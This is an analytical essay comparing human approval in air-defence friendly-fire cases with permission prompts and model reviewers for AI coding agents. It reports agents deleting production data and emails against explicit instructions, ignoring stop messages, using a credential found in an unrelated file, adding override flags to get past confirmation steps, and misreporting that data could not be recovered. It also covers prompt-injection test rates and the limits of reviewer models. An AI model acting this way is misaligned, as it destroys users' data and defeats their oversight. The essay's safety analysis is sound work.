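Willison's request for independent confirmation mainly concerned prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, made 720 such attempts against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. The reviewer may have contributed little to this result, since only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. The 720 attempts also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher named Rehberger reported attacks less than three weeks after the announcement that got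 past auto mode in three or four runs out of five. Those samples are too small to give a general success rate, but they show that some attacks can succeed.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such work. This advice is hard to reconcile with the experiment if reviewing by hand means doing what the testers did. Switching to Manual mode replaces the model's review with the user's instead of adding a second check, so a user who catches 14 per cent of dangerous commands would be much less safe after following the advice.

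The advice makes sense for a user who reviews much better than that, or who keeps the model reviewer on and adds their own check. Vorwerck's customers include both kinds of user. The engineer at Gusto switches modes and verifies each action on live systems by hand. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health stays in auto mode but has told it not to approve messages to other people, so the model still reviews everything else.

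Someone who switches modes for an hour's work on a live database knows what the database is for and will be held responsible for any damage. The testers had neither advantage, and even early in their sessions they stopped only about one dangerous command in six. None of these studies measured how much better people do when their own system is at risk.

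## AI agents that deleted data their users wanted kept

A permission prompt helps only if the agent has to wait for an answer. In July 2025, February 2026 and April 2026, three users found that an agent had started deleting data they expected it to leave alone. All three described the events in public posts. In the two cases involving databases, the hosting companies confirmed the main facts. The account of the third case, which involved email, is based on the user's posts and screenshots.

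In September 2026 TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. In October Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covered the loss of a finished television season. Cyera, which sells security software for AI agents, counts 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents did damage with no attacker involved, but as with the shootdowns, a count of accidents can't show how frequently they occur relative to use.

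### Replit and the code freeze

Replit is an online service whose agent builds software from requests in plain language. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people starting software companies, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with it. He declared a "code and action freeze" and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, told the agent to make no more changes without explicit permission. During the freeze, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

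The code freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr wrote that Replit's architecture made a true freeze impossible to enforce. The app also used a single database for development and live data, so an agent doing development work could destroy customer records. SaaStr accepted some blame because its team had never imagined that the two shared a database.

The reason for the deletion is less clear. When Lemkin asked, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries came back empty. One guess is that it took the empty results to mean that the database held nothing, in which case a destructive command might have looked harmless. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence for this.

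Lemkin had no chance to intervene. A post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) suggests that he discovered the loss when he returned to the project. The agent then told him that Replit could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he tried the rollback the next day and it worked.

The Stack was less sympathetic and pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described rollback as covering database changes. SaaStr replied that the agent had no access to this documentation, but Lemkin could have read it himself. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's statements about the deletion.

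The sources also disagree about an often-repeated detail, what the eleven warnings were about. SaaStr wrote that the agent broke the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes Lemkin's remark about the eleven warnings just after describing a different problem, the agent's invention of a database of 4,000 fictional people. The number of warnings matters little for the deletion, because another warning would only have been another instruction that the agent could break.

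Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, called this "unacceptable" and announced several changes within days. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically and restricted the agent to the development one by default. It also improved rollback, gave the agent access to the documentation and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan.

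Separate databases are the most direct fix for the deletion, because they protect live data even when the agent ignores an instruction. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a real freeze. The mode could stop changes while a user stays in it, but it could not keep part of the code off limits once the user lets the agent resume work.

Replit's later documentation describes a separate recovery method for each database. Rolling back to a checkpoint restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory, but does not affect production. Restoring the memory could erase an instruction given after the checkpoint, such as "ask before deleting".

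### OpenClaw and the instruction that disappeared

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. She came to trust it as a result, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

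The real inbox was much larger, and its size triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software around the model replaces the earlier part with a summary. According to Yue, quoted by Willison (2026), her instruction got lost during this step. The agent still had access to the inbox and a goal of tidying it, but not the condition she had attached.

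The agent began moving old messages to the trash in bulk. One command included a comment describing it as the "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. At 6.00 p.m. Yue asked from her phone what was going on. At 6.01 she told the agent not to do that, at 6.02 she told it to stop, and at 6.03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and "killed all the processes on the host", according to a message from her quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

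The posts that Willison quotes do not explain why her messages failed. The software may have held them until the agent finished its current run, or the model may have received them and carried on. Either way, the messages relied on the agent to stop itself. She could stop it only once she reached the computer and killed its processes, which took away its ability to act.

Weeks of success on the test inbox were poor evidence of how the agent would handle the real one. The agent obeyed the instruction while it was still in context, but the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so even a hundred more days of testing on it would not have shown what the agent would do afterwards.

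TechBriefly (2026) reported that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue could probably have recovered most of what she lost, but the posts do not mention whether she did. No outside source has confirmed her account, though as a specialist in making AI follow instructions, she had little to gain by inventing it.

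Afterwards the agent wrote that it had violated the instruction and promised not to do so again. The promise is worth very little, because the next session will begin without it unless the software saves it somewhere, and even a saved promise is another piece of text that the model may lose or fail to follow.

### PocketOS and a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had an agent working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's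 data. The volume contained the production database.

The agent had no obvious authority to delete the data, but in a file unrelated to its task it found a Railway token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion command. Crane said the whole event took nine seconds, so nobody had time to object.

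Several safeguards might have applied. PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's standing instructions prohibited the agent from guessing or taking destructive steps unasked. The rule that the agent later quoted covered only destructive commands in Git, the software that records versions of code, though a sensible reader would extend it to databases. Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. Crane does not mention whether he had set Cursor to ask before running shell commands, which would have been the most direct protection available to him.

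Railway also had a safeguard that gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its dashboard. But the agent used the API, the interface through which programs send commands, and deletions made there took effect at once. Like the hold on the Patriot launchers before the F/A-18's loss, Railway's safeguard did not cover every route to the dangerous action.

Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later nobody there could tell him whether the data was recoverable. The newest backup he could find was three months old. His customers spent Saturday without records of the people arriving to collect cars, and he helped them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

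Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data within 30 minutes of learning what had happened. Railway had kept separate disaster backups offsite. Much of the harm therefore came from the delay in reaching someone who knew how to restore the data.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, but Railway's public reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment. By that account, PocketOS had a token with the widest possible scope although narrower ones existed. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

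Both sides seem partly right. Crane was wrong if he meant that no narrower token existed. But the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes mostly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage web addresses for its live service, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the production volume. The tokens Crane requested, which would be limited by operation (for example, to changing web addresses only), would have addressed this problem.

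They also disagreed about who was to blame. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the API, which puts most of the blame on the customer's side. Crane mainly blamed Railway and Cursor. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, blamed Crane, arguing that Crane was trying to shift responsibility for his own decisions to "high-tech code-autocomplete".

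Alvim has a point about the backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deleted its backups, and a company whose customers depended on the data could have kept a recent copy elsewhere. He is less persuasive if he means that Railway was not at fault. Customers make mistakes with or without agents, and Railway decided that its API needed the same 48-hour delay as its dashboard.

That delay gives the customer time to stop a deletion. PocketOS noticed the loss within minutes, so it would have had ample time, but the delay would help less with an archive that nobody opens for a month. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make the scope of each token clearer.

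### What the agents wrote about their own mistakes

The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this explanation a "confession". Alvim objects that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking across a keyboard can. Futurism cautions that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

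When a user asks a model why it did something, the model produces a plausible explanation from the record of the session, which may not match the actual cause. The user can check some parts of the explanation, such as the command the model sent and the rules in its instructions, but what the model says it had assumed is much harder to check. Replit's agent confidently explained why the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin recovered it by pressing a button.

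### Asking the agent to ask, and making it wait

In all three cases, somebody had tried to prevent the action by instructing the agent. Lemkin and Yue told their agents to wait for permission, and PocketOS relied on rules in its agent's instructions. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

An instruction to ask first is part of the text given to the model, so it works only if it is still in that text and the model applies it to the case at hand and follows it. A lock is part of the software that carries out the action, or of the service that receives it, so it blocks the action until somebody approves it, even if the model's text no longer mentions the lock. Claude Code's permission prompts are locks in this sense.

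A small chance of failure adds up when an agent works for a long time. If the agent must rely on an instruction on *n* separate occasions, and each time has a chance *p* of acting without asking, then

chance of at least one unapproved action = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With an invented failure rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 per cent over ten occasions and 63 per cent over 1,000. The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is too optimistic for a case like Yue's. Once compaction had removed her instruction, the agent had no instruction in the session to ask about any later email.

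Instructions are still useful because they are easy to write and can cover cases that no programmer foresaw. One example is "don't email anyone who is on leave". They also reduce how often an agent tries something that a lock blocks. But when an action can't be undone, a user who relies on an instruction alone is depending on the same agent whose mistakes they are worried about.

Locks may also fail because they contain faults or don't cover every route. The one in Railway's dashboard, for example, did not cover its API. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and Cursor's agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to a critical bug in how the company's planning mode enforced its limits.

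An agent may also be able to bypass a confirmation step without asking the user. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes database tools that stop before destroying data and print an error message naming the option that overrides the stop. An agent trying to finish its task can add that option and rerun the command. In one case Madden cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables.

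Crane wanted a confirmation that an agent could not complete, which requires approval through a channel that the agent can't use. His suggestions, typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by email, might not stop an agent. The agent already had the volume's identifier and could probably have found its name, and an agent with access to the user's inbox, as Yue's had, could answer the email itself.

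Even a working confirmation step guarantees only that someone is asked, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. Yue would very likely have rejected a prompt to trash everything older than 15 February, because she knew she had not asked for that. A prompt for PocketOS's deletion would have been harder to judge if it had repeated the agent's apparent assumption that the volume belonged to staging.

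### Misreading, overreach and excess access

Three faults contributed to these losses. An agent can misread the situation, for example by mistaking production for a test copy. It can exceed its task even when it understands the situation. And it can have more access than the task requires, which increases the damage a mistake can do.

A fourth incident involved misreading, with little sign of overreach. In July 2026 a developer had Claude Opus 5 repair the structure of a personal project's database, hosted by Supabase. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to work out what needed to change. Prisma sometimes needs a "shadow database" for this, a disposable copy that it wipes without asking at the start of every run. According to AI Incident Database's *Prisma*, the agent gave the live database's address as that of the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The Russian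 news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) adds that backups saved only part of the data.

| Incident | Misread the situation? | Exceeded the task? | More access than the task needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Possibly, if empty query results suggested that there was nothing to lose | Yes, Lemkin had forbidden changes | Yes, development work could alter live data |
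| OpenClaw | No clear sign, though it had lost Yue's condition | Yes, she had asked for suggestions | Yes, making suggestions requires only reading |
| PocketOS | Yes, by the agent's own explanation | Yes, nobody had asked for a deletion | Yes, through the account-wide token |
| Supabase | Yes, it treated the live database as disposable | Probably not, since planning the repair was its task | Probably, since planning did not require the power to drop live tables |

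Approval works better against overreach than against misreading, because a user can recognise an action they never requested, but a prompt may not reveal that the agent has misread something. The Supabase developer would have seen a request to compare two versions of a database, with a long address in one field. Since version 6.15, Prisma has refused to run its most destructive commands for agents until a person consents, but this safeguard may not cover a comparison that wipes a database as a side effect. Madden does not state which version the developer was using, so the safeguard may have been missing.

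Restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do, whatever mistake it makes. If the Replit agent had been confined to a development database, ignoring the freeze would not have affected customer records. The OpenClaw agent could not have deleted any email with read-only access, even after losing its instruction. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its task requires.

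Limiting access is harder for agents than for ordinary programs, because an agent can look for more access. PocketOS did not give its agent the Railway token, but the agent could read the company's files, and one of them contained the token. In practice, the agent had the permissions of every credential it could find. A user who checks only the access they deliberately granted will underestimate what the agent can do.

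Narrow access also makes agents less convenient to use. Yue presumably wanted the agent to delete emails once she had approved its list, and a read-only agent would have left that work to her. She could have approved the list first and then given the agent permission to delete only those emails, but this takes more effort than connecting an inbox once. Madden admits that many people give agents their production credentials because it is convenient, especially on small projects.

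Prisma removed the dangerous operations in version 8, which has no command that resets a database and no shadow database. It also will not run a planned change unless the database is in the exact state the plan requires, which would catch many cases of mistaking one database for another. Madden works for Prisma and was promoting the release, but readers do not have to trust the company to see that an agent cannot misuse a command that has been removed.

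The protection covers only commands run through Prisma, so an agent that has the password to a production database can still delete the tables directly. Prisma therefore plans a service that will hold the password instead of the agent and make changes at the agent's request, after taking a backup. The agent could still request the wrong change, and the service might run it, but the data could be restored from the backup.

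## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nearly all the cases resulted from mistaking one thing for another, such as a jet for a missile or live data for a test copy. They differ in who made the mistake and in whether anyone able to stop the action could have recognised it. The table compares seven of the cases. It omits the 2026 shootdowns in Kuwait and near the Strait of Hormuz, because investigators have published too little to fill most of the columns. "Silence" can mean an aircraft that does not reply or an approver who does nothing.

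| Case | What set off the action | What someone misread | What silence meant | Time to decide | Did the approver have evidence the machine lacked? | Could anyone undo it? | Where the last chance went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | A descent that matched broad missile criteria | A friendly jet, as an anti-radiation missile | No IFF reply counted towards a missile; no approval meant no shot | About 1 minute | No, the battery had no data link | Only by aborting the interceptor in flight | The operator approved the shot without waiting for the track to turn |
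| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile track, then an order to ready the launchers | The track, and the effect of the order | If the operator did nothing, the system fired | Probably seconds | None known, though the system held speed data | Only by an abort within about ten seconds | The order to ready the launchers |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Unknown tracks soon after a real attack | Returning jets, as cruise missiles | Missing friendly labels made the jets look hostile | Not published; 92 seconds between shots | The carrier's crew did, but not the captain | Only by stopping the missile in flight | Nobody checked with the carrier before the first shot |
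| Vincennes, 1988 | An aircraft approaching during a gun battle | A climb, as a descent | Unanswered radio warnings suggested an attack | Under 1 minute at the end | The system already had the correct altitude | No | An officer passed on the descent without checking it |
| Anthropic's experiment, 2026 | A planted dangerous command | The command, as routine | No approval meant no action | No deadline | No, testers did not know the project | Nothing ran | The permission prompt |
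| OpenClaw, 2026 | A tidying task whose condition had disappeared | No clear misreading | The deletions went ahead | Minutes | Yes, the user knew she had not agreed | Probably, from the trash | Messages from her phone did not stop the agent |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A login problem and a powerful token | Live data, as a test copy | The deletion went ahead | Nine seconds | Yes, but nobody asked | Yes, from the host's backups | The host's API deleted the data at once |

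### How the trigger, the classification and trust combined

In the Tornado case, three weaknesses reinforced one another. Patriot's criteria matched too many kinds of object, which made false alarms likely. The crew saw the match as a missile symbol, and the published accounts do not suggest that the symbol indicated how doubtful the match was. The Army had also taught them to trust the system, so they had little reason to question the symbol. The number of wrongful shots depends on all three:

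wrongful shots = friendly aircraft encountered × share that match the trigger × share of those matches that the crew approve

Tightening the trigger to cut false alarms by 90 per cent may cut wrongful shots by less, because people's trust in a machine depends partly on how often they see it fail. Suppose a system raises 20 false alarms and a wary crew approve a fifth of them, which makes four wrongful shots. A tighter trigger raises only two false alarms, but a crew who almost never see one might approve 80 per cent of them. That makes 1.6 wrongful shots, a fall of 60 per cent.

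These figures are invented, but trust did shift this way in some of the cases. Echo Battery's crew refused to fire on fifteen apparent missiles the day after White's death. In the experiment with hidden software defects, programmers were most alert just after seeing the agent fail.

Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it handles unusual or ambiguous situations badly, and writes that rote drills made its operators brittle too. If so, the crew were most likely to fail in the same situations as the software, where a check matters most.

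Trust in a false classification only partly explains the loss of White's F/A-18, because it does not explain why an order to get ready led to a shot.

### Missing data on Gettysburg, unused data on Vincennes

The published accounts say Gettysburg's crew mistook unlabelled jets for cruise missiles, and they do not describe an over-broad trigger. The crew also missed chances to get the missing information another way. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that some communications went unacknowledged as aircraft returned, and The War Zone adds that the carrier and the cruiser gave aircrews conflicting information. Trust in the system mattered mainly because the crew relied on it to label friendly aircraft.

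The correct reading was available on Vincennes. The Fogarty report (Department of Defense, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, 1988) found that 7 minutes and 5 seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew about the aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that time, close to the four minutes that other accounts give for the whole decision. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire.

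The large screens in the combat information centre could not show altitude in real time, but the officer advising the captain on air threats had a console that could. The officer heard colleagues report a descent and passed this on without looking at the console, later explaining, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain trusted the officer. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

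The Vincennes crew wrongly trusted one another over their instruments, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. But like Patriot crews, they approved a classification because of where it came from, without comparing it with anything that might have contradicted it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He added that if nobody had called the aircraft an F-14, it would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. On that view, the initial assumption that the aircraft was hostile mattered more than the misread altitude.

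That assumption left the airliner with few ways to show that it was harmless. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), counts ten unanswered radio warnings, none on air traffic control frequencies. The pilot may never have heard them. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones and the flight was 27 minutes late.

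David Carlson, who commanded the nearby USS Sides, had reached a better judgement. Cox writes that Carlson pointed his ship's missile radar at the aircraft to see whether it would react as a fighter might. It did not, and it was climbing, so he concluded that it was an airliner. He did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture. The Department of Defense records a more limited judgement, that the aircraft was no threat, based partly on its course and its lack of radar emissions. Either judgement would have been useful to the captain of Vincennes, so misplaced trust in Aegis aboard Sides did contribute to the shootdown.

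Cox also treats the reassignment of the airliner's old track number as established. The Fogarty report found no sign that two aircraft shared 4131, the airliner's later number, but the old number could still have been reassigned. Even if it was, anyone who looked up the airliner under 4131 would have seen it climbing.

The agents' deletions fit the account less well. PocketOS's agent apparently misread its situation, but no person saw and accepted its classification. OpenClaw's agent may have understood exactly what it was deleting.

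### The advice of 2003 and the evidence of 2026

After the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Anthropic's 2026 experiment supported giving people less control over AI agents, because a model reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. These lessons conflict if they are treated as general rules about people and machines.

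But the 2003 advice did not call for more approvals of the kind Anthropic measured. Hawley defined effective human control as soldiers making the final decision, and wrote that "uncritical acquiescence" to the system's recommendations did not count. Most of the testers came close to such acquiescence when they approved clearly dangerous commands. Both lessons imply that approval is worth little when the person giving it does not examine the decision.

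The approvers also had very different workloads. US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 campaign, so most soldiers on watch never had to approve a shot. Anthropic writes that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day. Patriot operators have to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, while programmers have to notice one dangerous request among many similar ones. Asking programmers to approve every command adds thousands of trivial decisions, far more than the few important ones Patriot operators take on when they are given more control.

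The Patriot crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide and the testers had no deadline, yet both approved the wrong action, so time pressure alone does not explain the errors.

Evidence seems to matter more. Alpha Battery's officers held fire after examining flight data, and people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could see what an action would complete. The testers, who did not know the project, had much less evidence.

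The machine alternatives also differed. In 2003, the alternative to a better operator was to let the same software that had misclassified the aircraft make the decision. Claude Code's reviewer is a separate model that does not see the agent's explanations, so it can disagree with the agent. The 2026 result therefore supports using a second reviewer that is at least partly independent, but provides little evidence on whether to let a system approve its own classification.

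It is unclear how independent the reviewer is of the agent. The experimenters wrote the dangerous commands themselves, so the test could not measure how often an agent and its reviewer make the same mistake. The reviewer missed a somewhat larger share of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test than of the experimenters' commands, but the difference could be due to chance because there were so few real actions.

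Differences in workload, evidence and the machine alternative explain most of the conflict between the cases. The remaining question is whether a well-informed person with few decisions to make would be reliable enough. By 2017 Hawley had come to doubt this, even for trained crews, and Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

### Where the comparison between missiles and agents fails

The cases differ most in how much harm doing nothing can cause. After Iraq attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to be shot at before responding. A captain who waits for certainty may lose the ship. In the earlier example of a city under missile attack, firing saved lives on average even if the chance of a real missile was only about 1 per cent.

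For most agent actions, the calculation favours waiting. Suppose that a wrongful deletion costs 1,000 hours of work and that a check which would prevent it delays a harmless command by six minutes, or 0.1 hours. The check is then worthwhile whenever

chance that the command is harmful > 0.1 ÷ 1,000 = 1 in 10,000

A single six-minute check causes little delay, but an agent that runs 100 commands a day would spend ten hours waiting if every command needed one. The Patriot crews did not have this problem of volume.

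Agent actions are also easier to test and undo than missile launches. A developer can try a database change on a copy first, and PocketOS eventually recovered its data. An air defence crew may have a few seconds to abort an interceptor and can do nothing after it hits. But some agent actions can't be undone either, such as publishing a password or sending confidential files to a stranger.

Friendly fire also harms the way a force operates afterwards. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a study for the US Congress, reproduces an Army list of the effects of fratricide that includes hesitation, lost initiative and excessive supervision of units. The Air Force's restriction on Patriot after White's death could be an example of excessive supervision. A team that loses a database may also become too cautious, but its caution is much less likely to lead to deaths.

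Air defences face an enemy who can exploit any rule for holding fire. Crowe noted that an attacker might fly in a civilian air corridor or send a civilian IFF code to disguise the aircraft. Nobody was trying to deceive PocketOS's agent, and most accidental deletions involve no attacker.

The comparison with air defence is closer for agents that read web pages, because an adversary can attack them through prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI released a newer version of that reviewer before Anthropic published the results, so the second figure may be out of date.

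The same error can also repeat more widely among agents. If 1,000 users saw the same deceptive command and each had an independent 14 per cent chance of catching it, about 140 would stop it. A single model reviewing all 1,000 cases would probably reach much the same decision each time, so it might stop nearly all of the commands or nearly none. Even if the model caught more deceptive commands than people do on average, one kind of mistake could still affect almost every user.

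Air defences can also share faults, as the IFF software fault on Gettysburg existed across the fleet. Corrections can spread widely too. After Apollo Research's simulated attacks, Anthropic improved its reviewer and cut the share of attacks it missed from 12 to 7 per cent, although on new attacks the reviewer also began to miss about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Lessons about human judgement spread more slowly. The admiral who oversaw the Gettysburg investigation advised sending the report to dozens of Navy units and commands, according to Air Force Times, but each would still have to change how its people work.

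### The checks that worked

All these comparisons rely mainly on failures. If air defence crews faced 100 false alarms and correctly rejected 95, investigators would study the five shootdowns and find in each an operator who approved the shot. Someone who read only their reports might conclude that human approval never works, although it would have worked 95 per cent of the time.

A few successful checks are known, mostly by chance. Riggs's unnamed sources described Alpha Battery's decision not to fire, and Carlson's judgement about the airliner became important only because another ship shot the plane down.

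The same bias affects stories of deleted data, because users have little to post about when they refuse a dangerous command, but a post about losing a company's database may reach a large audience.

Software can at least record each proposed action and each refusal. Anthropic describes three actions by agents inside the company that its reviewer blocked. One agent tried to publish a report on a public site after its upload to an internal drive failed. Another tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A third needed to set up read-only access to billing records but chose a role with full administrative control.

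These examples show that the reviewer can stop serious mistakes, but Anthropic chose which examples to publish. Anthropic also reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". The figure is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests, because it also includes harmless commands blocked by mistake.

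## Designing confirmation and veto for AI agents

Stopping an agent to ask about a harmless action takes time, so a designer has to decide which actions the agent should ask about, what the user should see, and what happens if nobody answers. Researchers have tested some of the possible measures on people or agents, but others are inferences from the accidents that no experiment has tested yet.

### When to ask

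A permission prompt is worth its cost when

chance of error × loss if it happens × share of errors the user catches > cost of asking

Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of $10, and a confirmation prompt costs $0.50, or about 33 seconds of work for somebody paid $54 an hour. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, a prompt would save $1.70 on average early in the session, more than three times its cost, but only $0.50 after 50 or more prompts, which just covers its cost.

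Needless prompts therefore make the useful ones less valuable. In a hypothetical session of 60 actions, ten carry the $10 risk and the other 50 carry none. Asking only about the ten costs $5 and, at a 17 per cent catch rate, saves $17, for a net gain of $12. Asking about all 60 costs $30, and if the extra prompts lower the average catch rate to 11 per cent, it saves only $11, for a net loss of $19. Of the $31 difference, $25 is wasted time and $6 comes from reduced attention to the ten risky actions.

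The $6 figure holds only if prompts cause the decline in attention, which Anthropic's comparison of different testers does not prove. There is more direct evidence that frequent prompts lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, found that user review had contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habit among OpenAI staff who use Codex, the company's programming agent. A sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person had allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no checks.

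A designer rarely knows the chance that a particular command is wrong, but the size of the loss is easier to judge and is often enough to decide whether a prompt is worthwhile. If one command in a thousand is wrong and a user can undo the mistake with $20 of work, a prompt that catches 17 per cent of mistakes saves an average of a third of a cent per command. Even if the loss were $2,000, the prompt would save less than $0.50.

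Whether an action can be reversed is a better guide to when an agent should ask for confirmation than the type of command. Deleting a file, for example, is permanent only if no earlier version exists. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts show whether an action is recoverable and that irreversible actions get stronger warnings or an additional confirmation. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) summarises an experiment in which confirmations at chosen points during a task cut the time it took by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. These results do not show that people caught more harmful actions.

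### What to show

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in use consist of a raw command on a single line. Such a prompt probably would not have revealed the mistake PocketOS's agent was making.

A more useful prompt would include four kinds of information. The wording in this table is hypothetical:

| What to show | Possible wording for the PocketOS deletion | Why the cases suggest it |
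|---|---|---|
| The exact effect | Permanently deletes the volume that holds the production database, and its backups | The command gave only the volume's identifier |
| What the agent assumed | The agent assumes that only the test environment uses this volume | The agent apparently guessed this |
| Checks that failed, returned nothing or did not run | Nobody has checked which environments use the volume | Replit's agent received empty results, and Gettysburg's crew took missing replies at face value |
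| Evidence from a source the agent did not use | The hosting company's records show new customer bookings in the past minute | The Tornado's missing IFF reply both helped to produce the missile symbol and seemed to confirm it |

The last item would probably help most when the agent has misread the situation. If asked whether the volume belongs to the test environment, the agent would only repeat its assumption, but the hosting company's records do not depend on it.

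Hossain and colleagues tested part of this list. In one of their scenarios, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient and the file name both look acceptable. The researchers' best display quoted the user's restriction, named the exact file and recipient, and stated that the file was built from raw rows. It took these facts from a log of what the agent's tools had done, not from the agent's own account.

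Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined consequence, rather than leaving people to infer it from a log, lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain of events.

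The experiment did not test whether showing the agent's assumptions or failed checks helps. Those two items are inferences from the cases. The software behind the display did treat missing evidence as a separate result, "unknown", so that a gap in the log did not look like a passed check.

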